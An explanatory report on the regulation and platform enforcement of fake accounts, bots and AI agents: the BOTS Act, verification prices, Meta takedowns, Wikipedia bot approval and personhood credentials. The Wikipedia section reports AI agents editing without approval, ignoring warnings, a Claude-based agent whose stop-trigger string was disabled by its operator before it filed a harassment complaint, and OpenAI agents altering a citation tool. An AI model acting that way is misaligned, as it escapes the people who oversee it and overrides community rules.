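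The FTC sued under the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016. The act forbids circumventing the security measures and other controls that ticket sellers use to enforce their posted purchase limits. It also forbids some sales of tickets obtained this way. Sellers, not Congress, set the limits, and the government punishes people who evade them.

Key Investment Group said it never used bots. In its July 2025 lawsuit against the FTC, it complained that the agency treated the use of multiple accounts "as if it were the same as running ticket-buying bots" (TicketNews, 2025). A spokesperson called the act "a law designed to target malicious software", according to PYMNTS. In April 2026 a federal judge in Maryland refused to dismiss the FTC's case, finding that the law is not only about bots (Law360, *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC et al*). A constitutional challenge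 to the case also survived, and in May the FTC asked the judge to reconsider that decision.

If the April ruling stands, the FTC can enforce the BOTS Act without proving that any activity was automated. California's BOT Act requires proof that substantially all of an account's activity was automated. A limit on accounts or posting rates modeled on the BOTS Act would apply equally to 49 accounts run by an agent and 49 run by an employee using a spreadsheet.

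The FTC has used the act rarely, though more often since 2025.

| Date | Target | What the FTC alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Three New York ticket brokers | They evaded purchase limits with software and many accounts | Settlements of about $3.7 million in total |
| August 2025 | Key Investment Group, Maryland | It evaded limits on thousands of tickets | Still in court in May 2026 |
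| July 2026 | Elite Events and Tickets, Georgia | It regularly got around limits on purchases | $300,000 settlement |
| October 2026 | REPS & Company | It bypassed security measures to buy millions of tickets | Lawsuit filed |

The National Consumers League called the August 2025 case only the second enforcement of the act in nearly a decade, apparently counting the three cases from 2021 as one. A March 2025 executive order had told the FTC to "rigorously enforce" the act. Sicurella (2026) reported in *Georgia firm faces FTC fine for reselling tickets to Megan Moroney, Metallica* that Elite's settlement concerned millions of dollars' worth of tickets, so a broker might treat such a payment as a business expense. The case against REPS is probably larger. The FTC alleges that the company earned millions by exceeding the limits (*FTC Sues Ticket Broker REPS & Company Over Illegal Ticket-Buying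 Tactics*, 2026).

The act's main weakness is its dependence on the sellers. In a separate suit, the FTC alleges that Ticketmaster and its parent, Live Nation, decided in 2021 not to use an outside company's identity checks because the technology was "too effective", according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025). PYMNTS reports that the FTC also alleges Ticketmaster had noticed brokers with thousands of accounts by 2018, but warned internally that stricter enforcement could have a "serious negative economic impact". *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules* (Houghton, 2026) reported in September that the suit would go ahead.

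Social media companies have a similar conflict of interest. A legislature could ban people from evading a platform's posted limit on accounts, but it would probably also have to require the platform to enforce that limit. In the United States, such a law would raise First Amendment questions that laws on ticket purchases mostly don't.

### The price of an account

Most large platforms send new users a code by text message, on the theory that phone numbers are harder to collect than email addresses. Vendors defeat this check by renting out numbers from "SIM farms", banks of thousands of SIM cards, and passing the codes to customers.

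*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which tracks the daily price of these verifications in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. The researchers identified 17 vendors and built the index from four of the largest. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. A verification cost $0.08 with a Russian number, $0.10 with a British one, $0.26 with an American one and $4.93 with a Japanese one. Worldwide, the average was $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the study's leaders, called the costs "absolutely trivial", according to The Jerusalem Post.

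At $0.10 each, 10,000 verifications on X cost $1,000. Not every attempt succeeds, however. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21 percent of the time and another's worked more than 90 percent of the time. If N is the number of accounts, p the price per attempt and s the success rate, and the operator pays for failures, then

cost = N × p ÷ s.

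At the average US price, 10,000 working accounts would cost about $2,900 at a 90 percent success rate and $12,400 at 21 percent. Much of the difference came from the type of phone number. Many platforms now block virtual numbers, which often carry data identifying the business service that issued them, but a number on a physical SIM card looks like an ordinary customer's.

A platform that regularly removes fake accounts makes the operator pay for replacements. If it removes half of the 10,000 accounts each month and the operator replaces them, the operator needs the original 10,000 plus 60,000 replacements over a year. The table assumes that every attempt works, and its last row adds a hypothetical fee.

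| Cost of each account | 10,000 accounts | 70,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 (average for X) | $1,000 | $7,000 |
| $0.26 (average US number) | $2,600 | $18,200 |
| $4.93 (average Japanese number) | $49,300 | $345,100 |
| $10 (hypothetical sign-up fee) | $100,000 | $700,000 |

These sums matter more now that agents can do the writing. If one worker runs 100 accounts for $500 a month, running 10,000 accounts costs $600,000 a year in wages, and $7,000 for verifications adds little. An operator who replaces the workers with agents saves most of the wages, so the price of accounts becomes one of the few large costs that a platform can still impose.

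A high price for phone numbers in one country protects a platform only if the operator needs a number from that country. Roozenbeek points out that a Facebook account registered in Russia can post about American elections without most users noticing. On WhatsApp and Telegram, other people can see the number and therefore its country. The Cambridge team found that in the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 15 percent for WhatsApp and 12 percent for Telegram, probably because influence operations were buying local numbers. It found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. Facebook could give operators a reason to buy local numbers by showing where an account was registered, as X recently began to do, but many vendors already sell ways around such labels.

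Governments can also raise the price of fake accounts. In April 2025 the United Kingdom became the first European country to outlaw SIM farms. Russia has banned registering accounts for third parties, and by September 2025 vendors had stopped offering verifications with Russian numbers but still sold numbers from other countries.

### The Pakistan stockpile

Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026) describes more than 575,000 Facebook accounts, probably held by a wholesaler, that Meta disabled. A script had registered them in bursts, mostly in Pakistan, and nearly all were dormant. Meta believes the creators were storing them until they looked old and legitimate, and that other people would probably have used them for scams. At the average market price for verifying a Meta account, 575,000 verifications would cost about $46,000.

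Rate limits on posting had no effect here because the accounts hardly posted. The accounts also gave Meta's usual detectors no behavior to examine. Investigators noticed that software seemed to have generated the names, which combined Hindi words in ways a native speaker would be very unlikely to choose. The registration data contained other signs. A better name generator would avoid such odd combinations, so limiting registrations would be a more lasting defense than searching for odd names.

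Many sites restrict new accounts more tightly than old ones, but an agent with a stockpile of old accounts can get around that rule too. A site could count active days instead of days since registration, but an agent could easily keep each account active.

In the same report, Meta describes removing a network of more than 500,000 accounts and pages that used AI-generated images to find targets for gift-card fraud. The accounts' stated locations spanned many countries, but a small number of devices ran a disproportionate share of them. A cap on accounts per device would have made the network more expensive to run, though it would also affect families and internet café customers who share a device.

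### Approval of bots on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's volunteers have long used bots for repetitive work such as reverting vandalism. The English edition's bot policy gives three reasons for regulating them: bots can edit much faster than people, their individual edits get less scrutiny, and a malfunction can cause severe disruption. The 2024 version of the policy includes an approval process for bots.

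1. The operator files a public request that states what the bot will do, how fast it will run and whether a person will supervise it.
2. Other editors comment. The Bot Approvals Group, a committee of volunteers with technical experience, usually allows a short trial, and the operator checks the trial edits and repairs any mistakes.
3. The group approves or declines the task. Approval covers only that task, so the operator normally needs a new approval for a completely different one.
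4. The bot gets its own account, usually with "Bot" at the end of its name. Its page must prominently identify the operator, who is responsible for repairing any damage.
5. A volunteer with special privileges adds the "bot" flag to the account. The flag lifts some technical limits and hides the bot's edits from the default list of recent changes, so that people can still find one another's work there.
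6. Any administrator can block a bot that runs without approval or outside its terms. Many bots also have a stop button.

Bots should not exceed 20 edits a minute without explicit approval, and all but the most urgent tasks should run slowly enough for people to review the edits. Large-scale page creation also needs approval, even if a person does part of the work. Editors never settled what "large-scale" means, but nobody opposed a suggestion to define it as more than 25 or 50 pages.

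Wikipedia's policy also closes a loophole that the laws on shared accounts leave open. Anyone whose fast or numerous edits go against consensus or contain careless errors must stop or may be blocked, whether a bot, a person with a script or an unaided person made the edits. Wikipedia's editors therefore don't need to settle what share of an account's work is automated.

Approving a bot involves some judgment about content. Its task must have the community's support, and unsupervised bots generally may not correct spelling or grammar, because they would make too many mistakes. But the judgment is about the type of edit rather than any opinion it expresses, and the debate is public.

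### AI agents on Wikipedia

In August 2025 the English Wikipedia made it easier to delete articles that seemed to be written by a language model. Its first widely reported case of an autonomous agent came in March 2026, when an account called TomWikiAssist created several articles and edited others on subjects such as AI safety. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers who check new pages recognized the prose as AI-generated and flagged it. The account then disclosed that it was an agent built with Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

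An editor posted a string of characters that triggers safety features in Claude, and the agent stopped. Another editor blocked the account. About a week later, the blocking editor returned and asked the agent about its purpose. The agent answered at length and named a person as its operator. An editor posted the string again, but it had no effect, and the agent filed a complaint accusing the editor of harassment. The account's code history on another site indicated that the operator had changed the software in the meantime. Editors then blocked the account from writing even on its own talk page.

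IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) reports that Wikipedia blocked the agent because it lacked approval. The speed limit played no part because the agent edited at a human pace. The block worked, but only on one account. The rule about naming the operator failed at first because nobody had registered the bot. When the agent supplied a name, editors had to consider whether it was true and whether publishing it violated Wikipedia's rule against revealing people's identities.

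Approval by task may also suit agents poorly. According to Gizmodo, the agent wrote on its blog that its owner had told it to edit Wikipedia, but that it had chosen the articles itself and made changes without human approval. An operator can describe a bot that fixes broken links quite precisely, but would struggle to give the Bot Approvals Group a useful trial of an agent that decides each day what to work on.

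On March 19, Wikipedia editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which ignored warnings and connected through home internet addresses. The next day they accepted a stricter rule. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes the new policy, which prohibits using language models "to generate or rewrite article content" with a few exceptions. One exception lets people ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing and adopt some after reviewing them. Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* quotes Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who proposed the rule, as saying that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day".

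Wikipedia's new rule does not limit scale, since it applies even to a single paragraph that a person pastes in. It concerns how someone produced the text, whether or not the text is accurate, but editors mostly have to enforce it by reading. In AFP's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*, Jimmy Wales defended keeping AI away from direct editing but thought agents could still help by alerting editors to obscure news.

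In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said it had found activity by agents it believed belonged to a larger operator, OpenAI. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reported that the agents had edited without the required disclosure and approval. Almost all of the edits were tests in "sandbox" areas that ordinary readers don't see, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). The English Wikipedia's policy allows a very small number of sandbox tests without approval, so some of these edits might have been permissible there. But a few edits altered a citation tool, apparently to make it fetch data from other sites, and no exemption covers that.

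The foundation also reported millions of automated requests and hundreds of thousands of queries to one of its data services, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May. It found no evidence of a breach but complained about the effort needed to work out who was responsible. It asked AI companies to make their systems easy for nonprofit sites to identify. Wikipedia's approval system doesn't get the names of operators who never apply, so it works best on those who least need policing.

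### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential is a proof that an account belongs to one real person, designed not to reveal which person. Unlike an agent credential, it lets a site limit each person to a fixed number of accounts.

1. A person shows an issuer, such as a government office, that they are real and have not enrolled before. The evidence might be a passport, a visit in person or an iris scan.
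2. The person's phone creates a long random secret and sends the issuer a sealed version that does not reveal it.
3. The issuer signs the sealed version. It now knows that this person has a credential but not which secret the credential contains.
4. When the person joins a site, the phone combines the secret with the site's name to compute a code. The same person always gets the same code on that site and an unrelated code on every other site.
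5. The phone sends the code with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the code comes from a secret the issuer has signed.
6. The site checks the proof and looks for existing accounts with the same code. If it allows one account per person and finds one, it refuses.

Even if the site and the issuer later compare records, they cannot match the code to a name. A ban also lasts, because a banned person would return with the same code. So an operator who loses 5,000 accounts a month has to find 5,000 new people instead of 5,000 new phone numbers.

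Some people would sell or lend their credentials. If 10,000 people each accepted $20, an operator would pay $200,000, compared with $1,000 for phone verifications on X. The operator would also have to trust all of them not to talk to a reporter. Schroeder and colleagues suggest periodic checks to catch hijacked accounts. These checks would also make sold credentials expire, but each one would burden honest users again.

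Schroeder and colleagues also note that millions of people online have no identity documents, that biometric checks endanger privacy, and that dissidents and whistleblowers may need anonymity. The design above hides a person's name from sites, but the issuer still knows who has enrolled. A government that is the only issuer in its country could refuse credentials to its critics. It could also issue 10,000 credentials to nonexistent people for use by its own bot farm, and the privacy protections would make the fraud hard for platforms to detect.

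Having several issuers would reduce this power, but a person could then enroll with each of them. If five issuers did not compare their lists, a limit of one account per person would become a limit of five. Comparing lists would require a shared record of everyone who had enrolled, which is the central database that critics fear. Allowing five accounts per person may be acceptable if it avoids that database, since the aim is to stop operators with thousands of accounts.

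A credential does not prove that a person writes the posts, because its holder can let an agent use the account. A site that wants to prevent this needs another rule. If the goal is only to limit scale, one agent per person is tolerable.

### Legitimate users affected by limits

Limits also restrict people and organizations with good reasons to post often or automatically. A news agency may publish hundreds of items a day, and an earthquake warning service may need to notify dozens of towns within a minute. A platform could exempt newsrooms, but it would then have to decide which organizations qualify, much as Twitter had to decide which broadcasters were under state control.

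Wikipedia's approach avoids part of this problem by approving tasks instead of speakers. Any operator could apply for a higher limit by describing the task and accepting responsibility for mistakes, and urgent tasks could run faster. This would suit the warning service, which can apply long before an earthquake, but it would be less help to a protest group that forms overnight. A platform with hundreds of millions of users would also need paid staff to review applications, as the Bot Approvals Group does for Wikipedia.

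People with disabilities may depend on dictation software or an agent to write. They would rarely reach a daily cap, so a limit on volume burdens them less than a ban on automation or a detector that looks for unusual typing. A tool that describes images for blind users is a harder case because it might post thousands of replies a day from one account. Wikipedia's policy suggests a solution by recommending that bots make edits through the accounts of the people who direct them. If the image tool did the same, its replies would count toward the limits of the thousands of people who asked for them.

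Fees are harder to make fair. Schroeder and colleagues mention symbolic subscription fees as a way to deter botnets, but a well-funded operator could afford any fee low enough for the poorest users, even across 10,000 accounts. At $1 a month, those accounts would cost $120,000 a year, which a government could easily afford, while some people would have to leave the platform because they couldn't spare a dollar or pay online. A free tier with a low posting limit would keep those people on the platform, but at 20 posts a day each, 10,000 free accounts could still publish 200,000 posts a day. Personhood credentials have an advantage here because a person can get one by spending an hour at a local office instead of paying a fee, and an operator cannot do that 10,000 times alone.

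## What ten years of platform enforcement achieved

Platforms have enforced rules against fake accounts, hidden coordination and spam for about a decade, so there is a record to judge them by. Meta's list of its disclosures begins in September 2017, when Facebook announced that about 470 accounts, probably run from Russia, had bought some $100,000 of advertising over two years. Platforms now remove far more fake accounts than they did then. But the campaigns they remove often return in another form, and there is little good evidence on whether the campaigns or their removal changed what people believed.

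### Networks found and accounts removed

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), the August report that also described the Pakistani stockpile, reports hundreds of disrupted CIB networks. They came from 81 countries and targeted at least 135. Of these networks, 53 came from Russia, 41 from Iran and 14 from China. The United States was the most frequent target, followed by Ukraine and France.

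A count of networks gives equal weight to campaigns of very different sizes. In August 2023 Meta removed more than 7,000 Facebook accounts and almost 1,000 pages belonging to Spamouflage, a pro-China campaign running since about 2018, according to Tech.co's *Meta Deletes Thousands of Facebook and Insta ‘Spamouflage’ Accounts*. One of the Russian networks in the August 2026 report had 15 accounts and nine pages. The table shows some of the networks in that report. Its follower figures combine Facebook and Instagram followers, so they may count some people twice, and some of the followers may be fake.

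| Origin | Main audience | Facebook and Instagram accounts removed | Followers | Ad spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | France, UK, Australia and others | 1,259 | 280,500 | $100 |
| France and Spain | France and seven African countries | 14 | 189,600 | $21,400 |
| Iran | Azerbaijan | 111 | 100,800 | None reported |
| Iran | United States | 35 | 79,400 | None reported |
| Russia | Hungary | 6 | 15,200 | $1,400 |
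| Russia | France and other Western countries | 15 | 400 | $6,400 |

The network in the last row invented a think tank, the "International Burke Institute", and staffed it with AI-generated analysts. It spent about $16 on advertising for each follower it had when Meta removed it. The network run from France and Spain, probably by freelancers working for Russians, spent about 11 cents per follower. It attracted followers with patriotic advertisements that avoided politics first, then posted political material to them.

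The twelve networks for which the August report gives figures had about 1,700 Facebook and Instagram accounts in total. In its general campaign against fake accounts, Meta acted on 692 million accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth, but still estimated that fakes made up 4 to 5 percent of daily users. On a base of 2 billion daily users, that would be 80 to 100 million accounts.

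The rise from 692 million to 1.1 billion does not show that enforcement improved. One person with a script can attempt a million registrations in an afternoon, and blocking them all adds a million to the total without changing the number of fake accounts on the platform. The estimated share of accounts that are fake is a better measure, but outsiders cannot check it because they don't have access to the accounts Meta sampled.

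Counts of networks have a similar weakness. If Meta removes 50 networks in a year, it may have found 50 of 60 or 50 of 500. Some of its discoveries began with outside information. OpenAI led it to the Burke Institute, and The Washington Post's reporting had earlier led it to Rally Forge. Nobody knows how many networks attracted no such attention. Meta also publishes less often. It issued CIB reports monthly for about two years from early 2020, then quarterly. It published none between May and December 2025 and now publishes twice a year. Fewer announcements could therefore mean fewer campaigns, less investigation or a new publishing schedule.

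### Doppelganger after its exposure

Doppelganger is a Russian campaign named for its copies of real newspapers' websites. Meta first reported it in 2022 and attributed it to the Social Design Agency, a Russian IT and public relations company. The United States and the European Union have since imposed sanctions on the people behind it, and the US Justice Department has seized some of its domains.

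The campaign's earlier Facebook ads used chains of redirects to bring readers to its websites. By late 2024 it was mostly running images with a line of text and no link, and it made no effort to build an audience. Meta says its systems typically block these ads before anyone sees them. An ad without a link cannot take a reader to a fake newspaper, so enforcement had probably taken away the campaign's main method on Facebook.

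The campaign continued anyway. The ads stopped in late January 2026 for more than a month, and Meta did not explain why. They resumed in March, targeting Hungary before its election, and Meta removed the accounts before the vote. By late May the campaign was again targeting France and Germany, but no longer Israel.

Meanwhile the same organizations had started several smaller campaigns. The Social Design Agency used 14 accounts and seven pages, which had about 1,300 followers, to promote supposedly local news outlets to readers in the EU and Ukraine. ANO Dialog, which the Moscow city government founded, tried to help the "Strong Armenia" party in Armenia's June 2026 election. In another campaign it invented a research institute, asked Moldovans leading questions, and advertised the answers as polling data.

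The American part of that campaign promoted Kirill Dmitriev, a representative of Russia's president. It bought favorable coverage on pay-to-play news sites, but it also advertised genuine Reuters and Politico articles about him and surveyed Americans on whether they viewed him positively. Meta could act against the promotion of true articles because the people behind the campaign had hidden who they were.

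Meta concludes that "disruption displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them," but argues that constant pressure still lowers the quality of campaigns and limits their reach. The figure of 1,300 followers supports that view, but it covers only Meta's own platforms.

The campaign was much busier on X. The security company Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) describes a wave of posts from October 7 to 9, 2026, aimed at the US midterms, Israel's election and France's 2027 presidential race. Alethea attributes it to Doppelganger with high confidence. The operation worked in stages.

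1. More than 50 invented Israelis and French voters, with accounts about a month old, each published one short post.
2. More than 1,000 other accounts quoted those posts without adding any words, and placed the quotations as replies under popular posts by politicians, news outlets and sports accounts. Monitoring tools that search for keywords found no text to match.
3. Readers who clicked a link passed through a disposable domain, a page that disguised the destination and a redirect server.
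4. They arrived at a copy of Israel's Walla! News or France's Le Parisien or Le Point, with fabricated articles under forged bylines.

Each amplifying account posted only about once every 14 minutes, which many rate limits would allow. Together, the accounts produced an estimated 150,000 quotations. X's suspensions removed about three-quarters of these within days, leaving about 38,000 by October 10. The posts drew little authentic engagement.

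That was a fairly good result for X, but it probably did little to discourage the operator. All the amplifying accounts that Alethea sampled were created within the same eight and a half hours on October 5. Vendors charge an average of ten cents to verify an X account, so a thousand would cost about $100. The operator had registered the domains for the copied newspapers in May 2025 and kept them in reserve for 17 months. Google had already indexed the fabricated articles, so Alethea warned that AI chatbots might cite them in answers about the election even after X had suspended every account.

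Other campaigns have persisted as Doppelganger has. Matryoshka, another Russian campaign, targeted Germany's regional elections in 2026, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *An old dog with no new tricks* (2026). Alethea lists it as the first Russian operation found targeting the US midterms. Campaigns can also move between companies. Meta reported that terrorist propaganda networks returned to Facebook and Instagram in 2024 and early 2025 partly because enforcement on other platforms had changed. One company's statistics can therefore improve because its adversaries have moved to a competitor.

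### Buying fake engagement

Outsiders can break platforms' rules themselves to measure what enforcement misses. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Latvia has done this since 2019 by paying commercial sellers for likes, comments, views and followers. In the first round, the researchers spent €300 and received about 54,000 interactions on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube. Four weeks later, four in five were still online. The researchers also reported a sample of the fake accounts, and more than 95 percent were still active three weeks later.

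After a test in the fall of 2022, NATO StratCom COE (2023) concluded that no platform had improved overall since 2021. On average, platforms removed about 20 percent of fake accounts in 2021, 14 percent in 2022 and 13 percent in 2024.

In the most recent round, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (*Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, 2026) identified 30,011 accounts that delivered more than 100,000 units of fake engagement to 126 nonpolitical posts the researchers had made for the purpose, between September and November 2025. The average removal rate rose to 50.4 percent. The table gives the results by platform.

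| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks, 2025 | Fake engagement left after four weeks, 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 83% | 62% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 92% | 79% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | Not tested | Not tested | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 99% | 93% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 96% | 99% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 85% | 100% | 68% |

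The average gives every platform equal weight, whatever its size. VKontakte, a Russian network, raises it considerably; the other six average 43 percent. TikTok's 2025 engagement figure is also uncertain, because it is 83 percent in the report's text and 68 percent in its table.

The last column matters more to someone reading a post, and it shows less progress. VKontakte removed nearly all of the accounts but left the likes and comments that many of them had added. Bluesky removed more than half of the accounts but none of the engagement. A post can therefore still look popular after the platform has caught the fake accounts that inflated its engagement.

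User reports still achieved little. No platform removed more than a quarter of the accounts the researchers reported, and X removed only 2.5 percent, although its own systems had done well. TikTok was the only company that agreed to discuss the findings. It removed the fake activity from the posts the researchers showed it but left similar activity on the others.

The cost of the fake engagement is unclear because the report gives €252 both as that cost and as the total for a separate advertising test, whose two parts cost €130 and €121. If the engagement did cost €252, a thousand fake interactions cost about €2.50 in 2025, compared with €5.50 in 2019. The researchers also received about five times as many comments as in 2019. The comparison is rough because the mix of platforms and services has changed, but it does not suggest that enforcement has made manipulation expensive.

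The advertising test found a newer weakness. Fake accounts could buy ads, so the platform delivered the message and the operator did not need bots to spread it. The researchers bought ready-made fake accounts that could place ads on Meta's platforms, TikTok and YouTube, and set one up themselves on X. Their ads received 206,234 views for €130. Purchased comments on the ads mostly failed to appear on Facebook and TikTok, but Instagram showed more than three times as many as the researchers had ordered.

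These tests measure how well platforms resist cheap purchased engagement. A government with patient staff would use better accounts. Much of what the sellers deliver serves cryptocurrency scams and ordinary marketing, and in 2019 the researchers judged that more than 90 percent of purchased engagement had commercial purposes. But the commercial and political markets overlap. In 2025, some of the same bots also followed politicians or promoted content praising China's military.

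### A bot on eight platforms

*Social Media Bot Policies* (Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues, 2024), a study led from the University of Notre Dame, tested whether one automated account could survive. The team made the accounts by hand and wrote a program that opened a web browser, logged in and posted AI-generated material. They checked the posts regularly from June 10 to July 31, 2024. The bot eventually posted on all eight platforms: X, Instagram, Facebook, Threads, TikTok, Mastodon, Reddit and LinkedIn.

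Meta's platforms resisted most. Facebook and Instagram each suspended three accounts before a fourth succeeded, and Threads asked for a phone number once. The researchers suspected that repeated logins and empty profiles had led to the suspensions. TikTok showed frequent CAPTCHAs, which the researchers reduced by waiting an hour or two between logins. X and LinkedIn took no action, although both prohibited such automation. Mastodon's volunteers did not notice that the bot lacked the label their rules require.

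Radivojevic and colleagues concluded that every platform had failed to stop the bot. That is too harsh on Reddit, where the bot broke no rule because it posted in a forum the researchers had created for it. The posts also consisted of little more than the word "test", and the bot never replied to anyone, so users and moderators had little reason to look at it. The experiment shows that a bot could get onto the platforms and post, but not that it could campaign there for months.

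The suspensions may matter more than the eventual success, because an operator also pays for the accounts that fail. Four attempts are far too few to establish a survival rate, but they suggest that Facebook was already making bots more expensive while the other platforms were not.

Some platforms have become stricter since then. In February 2026 Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced more detection of automation and warned that X would probably suspend an account "if a human is not tapping on the screen", along with every account associated with it. He also said that X aimed to support legitimate uses of agents, in the same post, which *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites. X had earlier tested a $1 annual fee for new users in New Zealand and the Philippines.

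In 2025, the NATO researchers tried to automate account creation. Facebook and Bluesky suspended the accounts immediately. X and Instagram usually required a CAPTCHA, which a paid service could solve, and TikTok and YouTube let the program register without one. TikTok had shown a CAPTCHA at registration in the earlier Notre Dame test, so its registration defenses may have weakened since then, or may vary with the method of registration.

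### Mistakes in removing content

Meta has retreated from part of its content enforcement. In January 2025 it announced that it would end its US fact-checking program, in which outside organizations rated the accuracy of posts, and replace it with notes written by users. It also narrowed its automated enforcement to focus on illegal material and severe violations. It kept the CIB rule, which can be enforced without deciding whether a post is true.

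Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the company's first worldwide estimate of how often its content removals were correct. The figure was more than 90 percent on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta removed less than 1 percent of everything posted. If people publish a million posts and a platform removes 5,000 of them, a 10 percent error rate means 500 wrong removals, or one for every 2,000 posts published. Meta stressed mistakes as a share of all posts, but a user whose post has been removed will care more about mistakes as a share of removals.

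Neither figure shows how many violations Meta missed. A company can make its removals more accurate by acting only on blatant cases. Meta also judges its decisions against its own policies, which it loosened in the same year. The rate can also change quickly. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says a software bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals during a very brief period at the end of 2025.

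Meta's figures cannot establish that conduct rules produce fewer mistakes than content rules. The August 2026 chapter on CIB gives no error rate. Investigators examine CIB networks closely, often a few dozen accounts at a time, so mistakes are probably rarer than in automated content removal. Meta's much larger effort against fake accounts also enforces conduct rules, but it relies on software. If that software were wrong once in a thousand times, the 1.1 billion actions of late 2025 would include 1.1 million errors, though some of these would be blocked registrations that a person could try again.

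Platforms leave most AI-generated content unlabeled even where rules require labels. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, published 516 posts with AI-generated images or videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labeled 169 of them. AI Forensics' *Agentic AI Accounts*, a study of automated accounts that post AI-generated material on TikTok, estimated that the company was actively labeling less than 1.38 percent of AI content. Some accounts that posted prohibited material stayed up for months and reached millions of views.

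### Uneven enforcement

A company can write a neutral rule and still enforce it mainly where it expects trouble. Sophie Zhang, a data scientist whom Facebook dismissed in 2020, described this to the Guardian in 2021. In 2018 she found a network connected to Juan Orlando Hernández, then president of Honduras, that was inflating the popularity of his posts. It used hundreds of Facebook pages, which are meant for businesses and public figures, and made them look like ordinary people. Facebook took nearly a year to act, and Meta's list dates the removal to July 2019. A similar case in Azerbaijan, in which pages harassed the opposition, took more than a year.

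Zhang said that Facebook prioritized the United States, Western Europe and cases that might embarrass it in the press. Facebook disputed this. Hers is one insider's account, but the delays support it. In the Honduran case, a loophole also survived because rules and detectors designed around fake accounts did not cover fake pages, even though a reader could not tell the difference. Meta's current policy names pages and groups as well as accounts.

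Her account also suggests that the country figures may depend partly on where investigators looked. Honduras might not be on the list of 81 countries of origin if one employee had not pursued the matter outside her assigned work. Russia's 53 networks may reflect how active Russia is, how hard investigators look for Russian networks, or both.

Twitter is harder to assess. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, dismissed most of its staff and later renamed it X. A review of the period by Democracy Reporting International found that major platforms had scaled back their efforts on authenticity after Donald Trump's re-election in 2024, and that X, which Musk used as a campaign platform, had changed most. Yet NATO's tests found that X had become better at removing purchased engagement. After four weeks, 82 percent of it remained in 2022 and 43 percent in 2025.

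Both findings can be right, because a platform can detect cheap bots whether or not its owner promotes a candidate. Detection is a technical task that a small staff can largely automate, and bots annoy users and advertisers of all political views. Twitter was also far from effective before Musk. Radivojevic and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Twitter had suspended only 153 of 849 bots in a year-old data set, and a 2017 study in which more than 95 percent of sophisticated spam accounts survived.

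X has become less open, however. Its overall score in NATO's 2025 assessment fell slightly, partly because X did not respond to the researchers and published no new enforcement data during the test. X's latest transparency report covered 2024. Meta publishes the number of fake accounts it removes from Facebook but not from Instagram, where NATO's researchers found weaker enforcement.

Outside researchers have also lost much of the data they used to check such claims, even as companies publish larger numbers. In 2023 X ended free access to its programming interface, which many academic studies of bots had relied on. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that let journalists and researchers follow the spread of public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta offers a replacement, but access is more restricted. Pacheco and colleagues' method for finding coordinated accounts needs large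 collections of shared posts, so fewer people can now apply it independently.

### Effects on audiences

Removing a network matters most if the network would otherwise have changed what people believed or did. Outsiders usually cannot tell who saw a post, so they infer exposure from signs such as which accounts a person follows. Most research has focused on political campaigns, particularly Russia's around 2016, so less is known about commercial ones.

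Gregory Eady and colleagues examined the Russian campaign on Twitter in a 2023 article in Nature Communications. They had surveyed about 1,500 Americans several times in 2016, and they used the accounts each person followed to estimate how many posts by foreign influence accounts had reached that person's feed. One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and strong Republicans saw the most. In the last month of the election campaign, the average respondent could have seen about four such posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting.

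This is the best evidence that the 2016 posts did little, but it cannot exclude a small effect. Fewer than 80,000 votes in three states decided the election, about 0.6 percent of the votes cast there. A survey of 1,500 people has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, so it could easily miss a shift that small. The study also covered only direct exposure on Twitter. It did not measure the effect of journalists quoting the fake accounts, or how the discovery of the campaign affected people's trust in the result.

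There is even less evidence on the effects of removals. Meta often reports that it removed a network before it could build an authentic audience, as it did with an Iranian one found in late 2025. That may be a success, but a network with no audience might have done no harm if left alone. Removing the Iranian network that reached 79,400 followers while posing as American activists mattered more, if those followers were real. Meta's report does not include the number of real followers or the number of people who saw the posts.

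Results from 2016 are also a poor guide to conversational AI agents. The Russian accounts mostly broadcast posts to people who already agreed with them. The Zurich researchers' AI accounts argued with individual members of r/changemyview and changed their minds more often than human commenters did. Reddit differs from an election, but an operator with agents can now give each undecided voter a separate argument, which the Internet Research Agency did not have the staff to do.

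## Whether AI agents can still be caught by their behavior

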